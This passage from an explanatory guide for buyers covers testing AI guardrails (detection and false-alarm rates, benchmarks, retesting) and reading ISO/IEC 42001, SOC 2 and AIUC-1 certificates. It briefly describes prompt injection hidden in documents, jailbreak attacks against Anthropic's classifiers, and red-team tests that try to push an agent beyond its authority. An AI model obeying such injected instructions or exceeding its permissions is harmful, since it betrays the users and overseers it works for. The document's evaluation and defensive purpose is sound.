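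If *b* is the base rate of harmful requests, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, the share of flags that are correct is *db* / (*db* + *f*(1 − *b*)). Vendors' test sets are often about half harmful requests, and with *b* at 0.5, the same guardrail's flags are correct 99 percent of the time. That figure is accurate for the test set, but the lower one applies to the bank's traffic.

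The detection rate may also be lower on material unlike the vendor's examples. The second column below shows the same year with a detection rate of 60 percent.

| | 95% detection | 60% detection |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests caught | 950 | 600 |
| Harmful requests missed | 50 | 400 |
| Acceptable requests flagged | 9,990 | 9,990 |
| Total flags | 10,940 | 10,590 |
| Share of flags that are right | 8.7% | 5.7% |

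The guardrail now misses eight times as many harmful requests, but the total number of flags has fallen by only 3 percent. A manager who watches that total would not notice the difference.

A guardrail can be useful even when most of its flags are wrong. If each flag only triggers a request to rephrase, the bank inconveniences about one customer in a hundred, which it may accept. If an employee has to spend two minutes reading each flagged message, the year's flags take about 365 hours, more than 330 of them spent on harmless messages. An employee who finds nothing wrong in ten messages out of eleven may also start dismissing flags without reading the messages. For half of the flags to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.1 percent.

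### Collecting and labeling the messages

The bank needs two sets of messages because a random sample of its traffic contains too few harmful ones. If 0.1 percent of messages are harmful, a sample of 3,000 would include about three.

The bank uses the random sample to measure false alarms. The sample should cover every language that customers use and a period long enough to include unusual days, such as the end of the tax year. The bank must have a lawful basis for using real conversations for testing, and should first remove names and account numbers unless the test depends on them. The sample should be large because, by the 3/*p* rule that applied to Pieces's hallucination rate, about 3,000 harmless messages must pass without a flag before the bank can be 95 percent confident that the false-alarm rate is below 0.1 percent.

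Employees write the second set, which measures detection. If the guardrail catches 285 of 300 planted messages, its measured detection rate is 95 percent, and the true rate is probably between about 92 and 97 percent. If the 300 messages are split evenly among six harms, each harm has only 50, and catching 47 of them is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 84 to 98 percent. The bank should therefore write more examples of the harms that worry it most. Determined attackers often get past guardrails, so a detection rate from planted messages is best read as the rate for people who don't try very hard.

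Two people should then label each message independently, without seeing the guardrail's verdict. Testers often report their agreement as Cohen's kappa, which is 0 if the labelers agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 if they always agree. A low kappa usually means that the bank's written definition of the harm needs to be clearer. If two employees can't agree whether "you should really switch to our premium account" counts as financial advice, no guardrail can classify it correctly.

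An AI model is a cheaper labeler, but its labels need checking. In *Can Open-Source Guardrails Really Protect AI Agents?*, Mozilla.ai, which makes free software for running guardrails, describes asking one small judge model to grade the same items three times. Agreement between any two runs was low, with a kappa of about 0.26, and on one item the model gave contradictory reasons in different runs. The model was small and not built for this task, so a current large model would probably do better, but running the labeler twice is still an easy precaution.

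The bank should keep the planted messages secret from the vendor. It should also split them, using one half to choose the threshold and the other half only for the final measurement. If the bank picks the threshold that works best on the final test, the result will overstate how well the guardrail performs later.

A guardrail may score too high on test messages written by an AI model from the same company. In the first trial described in *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026), a small model from the French company Mistral caught about 97 percent of harmful messages, easily outperforming the other systems. An uncensored Mistral model had written some of those messages, and the researchers suspected that the small model was detecting that model's style. After they had another model paraphrase the messages, the small model's score fell to 94 percent, while the other systems' scores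 changed little. A buyer that uses a chatbot to write test messages should choose one from a different company than the guardrail's maker.

### What independent tests have found

Waibl and colleagues compared 33 systems from 17 developers, including guardrails and general AI models they had instructed to act as guardrails. None of the three researchers sells guardrails, and the UK's AI Security Institute gave the project a grant. Vendors have also published comparisons, including one by Guardrails AI that lists the company's own products at the top of most categories.

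For requests from users, the researchers assembled 1,100 harmful examples in 11 categories and 300 harmless ones. These are the results for some well-known guardrails:

| Guardrail | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B (Alibaba), strict setting | 94.9% | 0.0% |
| Lakera Guard, default policy | 89.6% | 20.3% |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 74.1% | 2.3% |
| Llama Guard 4 (Meta) | 70.4% | 2.0% |
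| Azure AI Content Safety (Microsoft), one run only | 52.9% | 1.7% |
| ShieldGemma 2B (Google) | 18.3% | 0.0% |

The scores differ widely for products that a buyer might shortlist together. The best one is free to download, so price is a poor guide to performance. The scores are probably higher than these products would achieve in use, because the researchers left out borderline requests and did not test real traffic.

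Qwen3Guard's false-alarm rate of 0.0 percent comes from only 300 harmless requests, so the 95 percent interval extends to 1.3 percent. At that upper limit, the bank would see about 13,000 wrongly flagged requests a year. The test shows that Qwen3Guard rarely flags everyday questions, but it is too small to show whether the bank would get 50 false alarms a year or 10,000.

The average detection rate can also hide which harms a product covers. In the same test, Microsoft's service caught 90 percent of hate speech and 93 percent of sexual content, but only 26 percent of requests about scams and manipulation, 13 percent of those that threatened someone's privacy and 7 percent of those about hacking. The low rates are unsurprising, because Microsoft designed the service mainly for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. It may suit a children's forum, but the bank worries most about privacy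 and fraud, and it could not tell from the name "Content Safety" that the product misses most of those requests.

Security researchers at Palo Alto Networks, which sells AI security products, tested the built-in guardrails of three cloud platforms in early 2025. Their Unit 42 report, *How Good Are the LLM Guardrails on the Market?*, does not name the platforms. They set every filter to its strictest level and sent 123 malicious prompts from a public collection and 1,000 harmless ones. The platforms' input filters blocked 53, 91 and 92 percent of the malicious prompts, and 0.1, 0.6 and 13.1 percent of the harmless ones.

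The second and third platforms detected almost the same number of harmful prompts, 112 and 114, but the third blocked 131 harmless prompts and the second only 6. Mathematics questions made up 95 of those 131. A bank's customers often ask about interest and repayments, so the third platform could be a nuisance for them, though a publisher might hardly notice.

Results like these also go out of date quickly. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* (2025), an earlier round of the *BELLS-O* work, found that general AI models did better than the guardrails on the market. It also concluded that none of the five commercial products it tested was good enough for high-stakes use. A year later, the best specialized guardrails matched the general models at moderating ordinary harmful content and were about five times faster. A buyer who knows only the earlier result might pay for a slower system that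 works no better.

### Familiar and unfamiliar material

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) compared ten guardrails on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 new ones. Young works at the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, and tested other organizations' free models. Qwen3Guard correctly classified 91.0 percent of the public prompts but only 33.8 percent of the new ones. The accuracy of IBM's Granite Guardian 3.2 fell less, from 56.2 to 49.7 percent.

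The two sets contain different mixes of prompts, which could distort the comparison. The public set contains hundreds of harmless prompts, while 135 of the 145 new ones are harmful. But a rough calculation from the paper's totals puts Qwen3Guard's detection rate on the public harmful prompts at about 90 percent, so its fall is real. The same calculation gives Granite Guardian a mediocre rate of about 50 percent on both sets, and it also misjudged about a third of the harmless prompts. Young recommends ranking guardrails by how well they generalize, but a buyer should consider overall accuracy as well as the drop.

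The cause of the fall is less certain. Qwen3Guard's developers may have trained it on some of the public prompts, in which case its score on them partly reflects memorization. The new prompts were also less blatant, so they may just have been harder. With only 145 prompts, all written for the study, the size of the gap is a rough estimate. Under either explanation, a score on a public collection is a poor guide for buyers to how a guardrail will handle messages unlike those in the collection. The bank's second column assumes a 60 percent detection rate on unfamiliar material, which is not particularly pessimistic.

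Changing the format of the material can have a similar effect. The Mozilla.ai test covered guardrails against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions for the AI in a document, as some job applicants do with white text. A guardrail called Sentinel caught 82 percent of the hidden instructions in emails but only 2 percent of those in tables. Another guardrail, PIGuard, caught 96 percent in emails and 94 percent in tables. A parcel company that receives applications as both letters and spreadsheets would need to test its guardrail on each format.

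PIGuard's false-alarm rate is less certain. The precision figures that Mozilla.ai published imply that it flagged about a quarter of the harmless prompts. Waibl and colleagues also tested PIGuard against prompt injection and found a false-alarm rate of 0.3 percent. The rates probably differ mainly because the two teams used different harmless prompts. At the bank's volume, the first rate would mean about 250,000 wrongly flagged requests a year and the second about 3,000. The bank can't learn from published results which rate to expect, but it could find out by testing PIGuard on its own traffic.

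That test should include a separate set of legitimate requests on sensitive subjects. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) reports that guardrails with few false alarms on one benchmark did much worse on harmless requests that shared a topic with harmful ones. Even the reference versions wrongly blocked between 9 and 18 of 70 such requests. A typical case at the bank would be a customer who asks how card scams work because they have received a suspicious text message and want to avoid being defrauded.

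*UniGuard* (2026) presents a small guardrail that competes with much larger models on several benchmarks, but warns that its results are not "a guarantee of safety in arbitrary future deployments." A vendor that uses such a model in its product could usefully repeat the warning.

### A test named after a law

A buyer in Europe may be drawn to a benchmark that mentions the AI Act. *Poly-Guard* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents one based on more than 150 laws, codes of conduct and company policies. The team came from three universities and Virtue AI, an AI security company that helped fund the work. They used AI to write requests that break a rule and similar requests that comply with it, then tested 19 guardrails at their default settings.

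On the part of the benchmark based on the AI Act, detection rates were 1.3 percent for Microsoft's Azure service, 27.1 percent for Amazon's Bedrock and 79.3 percent for a version of IBM's Granite Guardian. IBM's result is less impressive because the model also seems to have flagged roughly half of the compliant requests. That estimate follows from its combined score for detection and precision, assuming that compliant and violating requests were equally common, as the benchmark was designed to make them. The researchers deliberately used words such as "fraud" and "suicide" throughout the compliant requests, so this false-alarm rate is a poor guide to ordinary traffic.

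The bigger risk is that someone misreads what the test measures. A typical item is a request for help building a system that scores citizens on their social behavior, which the EU AI Act bans. Blocking that request keeps a user from getting advice, but it doesn't make the buyer's own hiring tool comply with the Act. A vendor could truthfully advertise "79 percent detection of EU AI Act violations", and a buyer could easily mistake that for 79 percent compliance.

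### Testing the system as installed

Published tests may use different settings from the buyer's. Qwen3Guard sorts messages into safe, controversial and unsafe. In the *BELLS-O* comparison, it caught 94.9 percent of harmful requests when "controversial" counted as harmful, but would have caught 82.3 percent if only "unsafe" had counted. The accuracy of general models used as guardrails also depends on their instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 classified 74.5 percent of requests correctly with a one-line instruction and 84.5 percent with a longer one, while some other models did better with the short one.

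The bank should therefore test the release, threshold and instructions it will use, through the same chat window its customers will use. This can reveal faults outside the classifier. For example, the installer may have connected only the input filter, or the app may send messages by a route that skips the guardrail.

The test should also cover what happens when the guardrail gives no answer. One general model in the *BELLS-O* comparison returned no usable verdict for about a fifth of the requests. The comparison left those requests out of the model's score, which is reasonable for a benchmark, but the bank's chatbot has to either let them through or block them. Letting them through makes the real detection rate lower than the published one, while blocking them raises the false-alarm rate. A guardrail that is too slow at busy times creates the same choice.

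Most modern chatbots refuse many harmful requests without any guardrail, so the bank should run the planted messages with the guardrail off and then on. If the model alone refuses 240 of 300, the guardrail alone blocks 255, and the two together stop 285, the vendor would credit its product with 255, but the bank has gained only the 45 that the model would have let through. Those 45 may be worth the price, particularly if they include the worst cases. The same overlap explains why the platforms' output filters caught two, one and none of the harmful responses in Unit 42's tests. In many cases the model had already refused, so the filter had nothing to catch.

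### Comparing the dashboard with human review

After installation, the guardrail's dashboard might report "10,940 threats blocked this year". The number is a count of flagged messages, and the bank knows that most of the flags are probably false. An employee can check by reading a random sample of the flagged messages. If the assumed base rate and error rates are right, a sample of 500 will contain about 43 harmful messages.

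The harmful requests that a guardrail misses are harder to find. In the bank's example, the guardrail passes about 989,000 requests, including 50 harmful ones, or about one in 20,000. An employee who reads 2,000 of them at random will almost certainly find no harmful ones. If the detection rate has fallen to 60 percent, about one passed request in 2,500 is harmful, and the employee will still probably find one or none. A random sample with no harmful requests is therefore weak evidence that the guardrail works, even if it looks thorough in an audit file.

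The bank can find more failures at lower cost in two ways. The reviewer can focus on messages that scored just below the threshold and conversations that led to a complaint. These cases show where the guardrail fails but not how often. To estimate the failure rate, the bank can send 100 new planted messages through the live chatbot each month. If the number caught fell from 95 to 60, the drop would be obvious in that month's results.

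The bank should also count the customers who gave up after a false alarm. A dashboard usually treats a blocked message as a success, no matter who wrote it. If 30 people a day mention a death while asking about a parent's account and the guardrail blocks them for it, the dashboard will show 30 threats.

### Retesting after changes

A new version of a guardrail can be worse for a particular buyer even if it is better overall. *Poly-Guard* reports that Meta's Llama Guard improved a great deal on social media content between its first and fourth versions, but its detection rate on requests based on the AI Act fell from 53.4 percent in version 2 to 3.8 percent in version 4. A company that had chosen version 2 for those requests and then accepted an automatic update to version 4 would have lost nearly all of that protection.

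An update to a chatbot can break a guardrail even when the guardrail itself is unchanged. Some guardrails are probes, small classifiers that use the AI model's internal signals as well as or instead of its text. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) reports that when a developer updates the model but not the probe, the probe's old threshold can stop producing the error rates it was chosen for. Setting a new threshold largely fixed this in the experiments, but someone has to know that it is needed.

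A bank should rerun the planted messages after any change to the model, the guardrail, the threshold or the chatbot's instructions, and when it adds a language or a service. A bank that rents both its chatbot and its guardrail may not hear about such changes, so the contract should require notice. Part of the test set should stay the same each time so that the results are comparable. The rest should be new, because a few rounds of fixes will have fitted the guardrail to the old messages.

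### A filter that measurably reduced one harm

The best evidence that a guardrail can work comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), by Sharma, Tong and colleagues, describes narrow filters, meant mainly to stop people from getting detailed help with chemical and other weapons of mass destruction. The researchers wrote a "constitution", a plain-language list of what the filters should block and allow. An AI model used it to generate large numbers of training examples, including harmless chemistry questions. The researchers then used these examples to train one classifier for prompts and another for answers.

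Anthropic then sent 10,000 artificial attack prompts to the same model with and without the filters. The filters cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 86 percent to 4.4 percent. They also raised the share of real user traffic that the system refused by 0.38 percentage points and required about 24 percent more computing power. A successor that Anthropic published in January 2026 checks all traffic with a classifier that uses little computing power and sends only suspicious exchanges to one that uses more. Its reported refusal rate on real traffic was 0.05 percent.

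Anthropic tested its own product, and computer-generated attacks may be easier to stop than those of a patient human. But the study has most of what accessiBe's advertising lacked. Anthropic specified the harm, compared the system with and without the filter, and reported the burden on ordinary users and how many attacks still got through. These results are hard to reconcile with the view that all guardrails are compliance theater.

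Anthropic's classifier results are much less useful as evidence for a general compliance product. Anthropic chose one kind of harm that experts can define fairly well, controlled the model, the filters and the training data, and had the money to keep attacking and retraining its own system. Waibl and colleagues left these classifiers out of their comparison because developers normally run them around their own models rather than sell them separately. A product that promises to cover "all major AI regulations" has no comparable definition of harm. If its vendor cites Anthropic's results, the bank can ask for the same before-and-after figures for the vendor's own filter, covering the harms on the bank's list.

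The bank may benefit from Anthropic's filters anyway if its chatbot runs on a Claude model that has them. The filters would help stop a customer from getting weapons advice, but they would not affect what the chatbot tells people about overdrafts.

### Wrong advice and biased ranking

A customer asks a bank's chatbot how long the bank waives overdraft fees for new accounts. The chatbot says 60 days, but the correct answer is 30. A content filter passes both messages because the question is legitimate and the reply contains no forbidden words. Burt, Maietta and Posniewski argue in *AI guardrails are not enough and governance teams should understand why* that legal liability tends to come from cases like this one, including plausible but inaccurate financial or medical guidance and unintended discrimination. They write that a company that relies on guardrails alone "may just be managing appearances."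 They work for Luminos.AI, which sells AI governance software, and offer no data on how common such cases are, but anyone can easily confirm the mechanism by asking any chatbot a single question.

Some guardrail products include a "grounding check", which compares an answer with the company's own documents. It could catch the 60-day error if those documents include an up-to-date fee schedule. Unit 42 did not include these checks in its tests, and Burt and colleagues consider them too limited to cover much of the risk. The bank can test one directly by having staff write 200 questions whose answers they know, phrase them as customers would, and grade the replies both with and without the check. Staff should also record how serious each error is, since an incorrect branch opening time harms the customer less than an incorrect mortgage rate.

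Biased ranking needs a different test, because no single score reveals it. The parcel company could take 500 real applications, copy each one, changing only details that indicate the applicant's sex, such as the first name, and compare the two scores. If the women's versions average 4 points lower, the tool is reacting to sex. Finding no difference is less conclusive, because the tool might still mark down a career break, which is more common among women and would appear in both copies. So the company should also compare how often real men and women with similar qualifications reach the interview stage.

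Companies can also buy software for this comparison, and that software needs checking too. In 2023 the World Privacy Forum, a US nonprofit research group, reviewed 18 AI governance tools, meaning guidance, scoring methods and software that governments and international bodies had published or recommended. Kaye and Dixon's report on the review, *Risky Analysis*, found that more than a third included or recommended faulty methods. Some relied on SHAP and LIME, two popular ways to estimate how much each input contributed to an AI system's decision, although researchers had shown that both can give misleading explanations of complex models.

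Others used the "four-fifths rule", a rule of thumb that US agencies adopted for hiring in 1978. It treats a selection process as suspect if one group's success rate is less than 80 percent of the most successful group's. The review objected to tools that used it as an automatic fairness test for other purposes and in other countries, where it has no legal standing.

The rule can mislead even in hiring. If the parcel company's tool accepts 3,000 of 10,000 men and 2,500 of 10,000 equally qualified women, the ratio is 83 percent and the tool passes the 80 percent threshold, although a gap that large would almost never arise by chance in groups of that size. If a small depot accepts 4 of 10 men and 3 of 10 women, the ratio is 75 percent and the tool fails, although accepting one more woman would have made the rates equal. Software that passes the first case and fails the second applies the rule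 correctly, but the company would then investigate the depot and miss the case with much stronger evidence of a disparity.

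## Reading an AI certificate

The bank's tests show how a guardrail handled a set of messages, but not how the vendor runs the product from month to month, including who may change a threshold and what staff do after a complaint. Vendors usually answer such questions with a certificate or an audit report. In either document, a buyer should look for the holder, the systems and sites in scope, the standard and its version, what the assessor examined, the period covered, the exceptions and the expiry date.

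The answers depend heavily on the type of document. The table compares ISO/IEC 42001 and SOC 2 with AIUC-1, a newer standard for AI agents (systems that can take actions such as issuing a refund).

| | ISO/IEC 42001 | SOC 2 Type II | AIUC-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | An organization's management of AI | A service's controls, mainly for security | A particular AI agent |
| Assessor's work | Interviews staff, observes work and reads records | Tests samples of the controls' operation | An auditor reviews evidence, and the standard's owner attacks the agent |
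| Period | Three years, with yearly audits | A past period, often 6 to 12 months | 12 months, with tests at least every three |
| Exceptions | In a confidential audit report | In the report itself | In the audit report and test results |
| Issuer | A certifier | An accounting firm | The standard's owner |

### What an ISO/IEC 42001 auditor examines

Certifiers have to follow rules too. *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), a checklist from NABCB, India's accreditation board for certifiers, reproduces many of them. These include requirements from ISO/IEC 42006, the standard for ISO/IEC 42001 audits.

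In stage 1 of the two-stage audit, the auditor reads the company's documents, such as its AI policy, risk assessment and statement of applicability. The last of these lists the controls the company applies and gives its reasons for leaving out any of the 38 in the standard's annex.

In stage 2, the auditor checks whether staff follow the documents, by interviewing them, watching them work and reading records. According to LRQA's *ISO 42001 Client Information Note*, the auditor also confirms that the company has carried out at least one internal audit and one management review. At a guardrail vendor, the auditor might pick several recent threshold changes and ask who approved each one.

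The company can tell the certifier in advance that some material, such as source code or raw data, is too confidential to show. The certifier must then decide whether it can audit the management system properly without that material, and it must not go ahead if it can't.

An auditor who finds a breach of the standard records a "nonconformity". Before the certifier issues a certificate, the company must correct any major nonconformity and the certifier must verify the correction. For a minor one, the company only needs an acceptable plan to correct it. A company can therefore receive a certificate with known minor faults, and the certificate does not have to list them. They appear in the audit report, which the certifier keeps confidential, so the buyer has to ask the vendor for a copy.

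After certification, the certifier returns at least once a year for a smaller "surveillance" audit, and the company needs a full recertification audit in the third year. Amazon Web Services, for example, obtained its certificate for four AI services in November 2024 and reported a year later that its first surveillance audit had no findings.

### One certificate, line by line

Automation Anywhere sells software that automates office work, including AI agents. The audit firm A-LIGN certified its AI management system in October 2025, and the certificate is public. This table goes through A-LIGN's *Certificate of Registration* (2025):

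| Line | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Holder | Automation Anywhere, Inc. | Whether subsidiaries are included |
| Standard | ISO/IEC 42001:2023 | Nothing |
| Products | All AI-based automation products and services delivered to customers | How well any of them works |
| Hosting | Amazon and Google clouds that the company manages | Software that customers host themselves |
| Roles | AI provider and AI user | Why "AI producer" is missing |
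| Controls | Statement of applicability, version 1.2, June 4, 2025 | Which controls the company left out |
| Site | Headquarters in San Jose, California | Teams that work elsewhere |
| Exceptions | None listed | Any minor nonconformities |
| Dates | Issued October 21, 2025; expires October 21, 2028 | Whether the certificate is still in force |

The scope statement on Automation Anywhere's certificate from A-LIGN is unusually informative. *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 Customer Guidance and Gap Analysis* (2025), from the British certifier ISOQAR, recommends that a scope statement name the organization's role, its activities, their boundaries and the statement of applicability. A-LIGN's certificate contains all four. It also names the outside services through which Automation Anywhere uses other firms' language models, including Azure OpenAI and Google Vertex. Their inclusion means that A-LIGN looked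 at how the company manages its use of those models, not that it assessed OpenAI or Google.

The roles are harder to interpret. ISOQAR defines an AI producer as an organization that designs, develops, tests and deploys products that use AI. A-LIGN's certificate describes Automation Anywhere's staff as doing all four and mentions "homegrown" models, but lists the company only as a provider and user. The mismatch may be only a matter of labels. A buyer that depends on one of the company's own models could still ask whether the statement of applicability includes the controls for developing them.

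The expiry date does not show whether the company has passed its first surveillance audit, because the certificate was issued before that audit. Under the rules that NABCB reproduces, the audit must take place within 12 months of the certification decision, in this case by October 21, 2026. A buyer can ask A-LIGN about the certificate, because certifiers must confirm a certificate's status and scope on request.

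The certificate supports a fairly strong conclusion about management, because an outside auditor found in October 2025 that Automation Anywhere had a working system for controlling the AI in the products it sells. But a buyer can't use it to estimate how often one of the company's agents would make an error such as paying the same invoice twice. A-LIGN's small print states that the certificate "shall in no way imply" that the company's products or services are certified.

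The ISO/IEC 42001 certification mark must not appear on a product, on its packaging, or anywhere else that might suggest the product itself conforms. A vendor may advertise that it has a certified AI management system, but a "certified AI agent" badge based on the same certificate would break this rule.

### Scopes that miss what the buyer uses

Other certificates have scopes that a hurried buyer could misread. LL-C's *Certificate No. 450027* (2026), issued to the Danish company Auditdata, covers the "use" of AI to support software development, consulting and internal processes. It would be good evidence that the company supervises developers who write code with an AI assistant. If the company also sold an AI product, the buyer would have to ask whether the scope included it.

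*Certificate n° 72849* (2025), issued to the Italian branch of the accounting firm EY, lists the activities and sites only in an annex and is not valid without it. The certified "organization" may also be smaller than the name suggests, since it can be a single department, according to AIQI's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001*.

A buyer does not inherit its supplier's certificate. AWS's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023* states that customers are not certified by association, though AWS's certification may make theirs easier to obtain. A small change can also take a customer outside the scope of a supplier's certificates. For several other ISO standards, AWS's *ISO and CSA STAR Certified* lists Bedrock, a service for building on AI models, but excludes Bedrock Marketplace. A developer at the bank could move the chatbot to a Marketplace model without realizing that those certificates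 no longer apply.

Certification can also differ between the business and consumer versions of a product. Anthropic lists ISO/IEC 42001 and SOC 2 among the credentials for its commercial products and deals with consumer accounts on a separate page. A recruiter at the parcel company who pastes applications into a personal account may be using a service outside the scope the company checked.

### What is in a SOC 2 report

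A SOC 2 is an accountant's report, often more than 50 pages long, although vendors tend to display it as a badge. Buyers normally have to sign a confidentiality agreement to read it. The report contains the auditor's opinion, a signed statement from the vendor's management and a description of the system, according to A-LIGN's *A Guide to SOC 2 Reporting*. A Type II report also describes each test the auditor performed and its result.

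The first thing to look for is the auditor's opinion. *What Is SOC 2 Compliance?*, by the audit firm Linford & Co, describes a vendor that passed off its own document as a SOC 2 report. The document had a statement from management, a good system description and a list of controls, but no auditor's opinion.

The auditor's opinion can take four forms. An "unqualified" opinion, which can sound negative to a reader unfamiliar with the term, means that the auditor found the controls satisfactory overall. A "qualified" opinion means that they were satisfactory except for stated problems. An "adverse" opinion means that the problems were too widespread for a qualified opinion, and a "disclaimer" means that the auditor could not reach a conclusion.

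The next thing to check is which subjects the audit covered. SOC 2 has five categories: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Only security is compulsory, so a vendor that handles sensitive conversations may have a SOC 2 report that omits privacy. arc42's *SOC 2* lists the 2017 criteria, with guidance revised in 2022, as current, so their age is no cause for alarm.

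Linford & Co's *SOC 2 Type 2 Reports* explains that the SOC 2 criteria are fixed, but each vendor chooses its own controls to meet them. To prevent unauthorized changes, one guardrail vendor might require a second employee to approve every new threshold, while another might only review a list of changes each quarter, and both could receive an unqualified opinion.

A Type I report would cover only whether the approval rule was well designed and in place on a certain date. For a Type II report, the auditor would also sample the threshold changes made during the period and look for the approvals. If one is missing, the report lists an exception, usually with management's explanation. The opinion can still be unqualified if the auditor considers the lapse minor, so the bank should read the test results as well as the opinion.

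Samples can also miss problems. Suppose the vendor changed thresholds 200 times during the period and skipped the approval ten times. If the auditor picks 25 changes at random, there is about a one in four chance that the sample will include none of the ten and the report will show no exception. ISO/IEC 42001 auditors also work from samples, and they must include a disclaimer about this in their reports.

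The vendor's SOC 2 report may also exclude the vendor's own suppliers, such as the company that hosts its software, in which case the bank needs those suppliers' reports as well. The report may also list controls that customers must operate themselves. If the vendor assumes that the bank will remove the accounts of employees who leave, and nobody at the bank does it, a former employee could still lower the threshold.

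A SOC 2 report has no official expiry date, but it becomes less useful as time passes after the period it covers. Vendors often cover the gap with a "bridge letter" stating that nothing important has changed. The vendor writes this letter, and no auditor has tested it.

Some companies publish which products their reports cover. OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026) does so for eight business products, with columns for SOC 2 Type II and two ISO standards on information security and privacy. ChatGPT Enterprise has all three check marks and ChatGPT Business has two. A blank can mean "not in scope" or "not applicable", so a buyer has to ask which.

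### What AIUC-1 adds

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a US startup, launched the AIUC-1 standard in 2025. The standard has more than 50 controls in areas such as security, reliability and accountability. Unlike ISO/IEC 42001 and SOC 2, it requires tests of how the AI behaves.

Schellman, the first firm authorized to audit against the standard, describes the process in *What is AIUC-1?* (2026). The vendor and the assessors first agree on which agent to examine. AIUC then looks for gaps in the vendor's safeguards and policies and helps close them. Next, AIUC tests the agent for problems such as false statements, leaked data, harmful output and unsafe use of its tools. Finally, an outside auditor reviews the evidence and decides whether the agent conforms. Most companies finish in four to eight weeks. AIUC issues the certificate, which lasts 12 months and stays valid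 only if the agent undergoes technical testing at least every three months, according to Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification*.

AIUC gave an example in July 2026 to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. AIUC's *Response to Consultation* describes the risk that an agent attempts an unauthorized refund or uses the wrong payment tool. The vendor shows how it has restricted the agent's tools, limits transactions and logs each action. A tester then tries to make the agent exceed its authority. This resembles a planted-fault test, and it comes much closer to giving the bank the information it wants than an interview about refund policy would.

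The result still depends on which agent the vendor submits. The security executive Lenny Zeltser points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that the standard does not define "AI agent", so the vendor decides what counts as one and which tools and data flows to include. Documents alone can satisfy some controls on safety and harm to society. Zeltser advises buyers to ask which model versions and tools the audit covered and to request the latest quarterly results, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit.

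The bank should also ask what share of attacks the agent resisted. A certificate records that the agent passed, but if the acceptance level was 80 percent, an agent that resisted 99 percent of attacks and one that resisted 85 percent could both have passed. Testing after the gaps have been closed is sensible, but the results then describe only the repaired version that AIUC tested.

AIUC warns that certification should not be taken as a guarantee of safety, and that assessing the underlying model cannot show whether a particular installation is properly controlled. It recommends a new, targeted assessment after changes to the model, its instructions, tools, permissions or transaction limits. If a bank buys a certified agent that answers questions about balances and later lets it make payments, the certificate may not cover the added risk. AIUC also wrote the standard and sells insurance for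 certified agents, which bears on its independence.

### Are management certificates empty?

In MSSP Alert's *MSSPs need to look beyond AI compliance badges*, John Callery, co-founder of the AI company ReflexAI, argues against relying on certificates. Two companies with identical certificates can differ radically in how secure they are, because the frameworks require "sufficient" controls and auditors judge what is sufficient. Auditors also rely on evidence that the company selects, and the product may change many times between audits.

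Callery's argument is about security, but it applies even more to ISO/IEC 42001, because the certified company sets many of its own objectives. A guardrail vendor could promise to review every complaint within 30 days, keep that promise for three years, and still sell a product that misses 40 percent of harmful messages. Meyer and Rowan described this pattern, in which organizations count activities instead of results.

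Callery overstates part of the criticism in writing that auditors don't ask probing questions. The rules for ISO/IEC 42001 require auditors to interview staff and observe work as well as read documents. They must also determine whether the vendor has achieved its objectives. If one objective were to catch at least 90 percent of planted messages each month, the auditor would have to examine those results. How much a buyer can learn about outcomes from the certificate therefore depends largely on the objectives, which the buyer can ask to see. Objectives with no error rates or other measured results would support Callery's view.

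Defenders of certification claim less than many badges imply. BSI, which sells ISO/IEC 42001 certification, accepts that the standard does not guarantee compliance with any single regulation, but argues that it provides what most regulations call for, such as documented risk assessments, defined controls and human oversight. The EU AI Act will require several such procedures for high-risk systems.

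Procedures are most useful after something goes wrong. Suppose the bank's chatbot has been telling customers that the overdraft waiver lasts 60 days instead of 30. If the bank keeps records and has put someone in charge of the fee schedule, it can find the outdated document, correct it and contact the customers who received the wrong answer. Without these procedures, it may be unable to tell how many customers the chatbot misled. Callery also values the controls behind certificates and calls certificates "a floor".

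In accessibility, too, good procedures do not guarantee good results. A shop can have an accessibility policy and a trained team and still have a checkout page that blind customers cannot use. But anyone with the right skills can test the page against WCAG, and a formal claim of conformance must give its date, the version and level of the guidelines, and the pages it covers. An outsider cannot check an AI management system this way, because the evidence is in the company's internal records. The reader has to trust the certifier's judgment, which makes a careless audit harder to detect.

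Certified organizations have not been shown to get better results from their AI. Schellman, Zeltser, AWS and Callery discuss the value of certification, but none cites a study that compares errors or harm at certified and uncertified companies. NTIA's *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024), a US government report, concludes only that voluntary certification "could" help buyers and encourage competition if it is rigorous and independent enough.

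Companies that already manage AI well probably find it easier to get certified, so comparing certified companies with uncertified ones would not show whether certification itself helps. A researcher could instead track one measure, such as wrong answers per 1,000 customer questions, at companies that certify early and at similar ones still waiting for their audit. Few companies have held an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate long enough for that, since the standard was published only in December 2023. For now, a buyer can ask a certified vendor for its error figures from before and after certification. If the management system works as the standard intends, the vendor should have at least some of them.

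## Checking the certifier

Any certificate depends on an examiner whom the buyer has probably never met. The company being examined usually chooses the examiner and pays the fee, since buyers rarely offer to, so an examiner who refuses a certificate may lose a client. The privacy certifier TRUSTe is a good first case because a researcher measured how trustworthy its certified websites were and a regulator later investigated its reviews.

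### Sites with a seal and sites without one

In January 2006 more than 1,500 websites held TRUSTe's privacy seal. Microsoft and eBay were among the companies that displayed it. The economist Benjamin Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, asked whether visitors had any reason to trust a site more because of the seal. (Lauren Edelman, who studied civil rights law, is a different researcher.)

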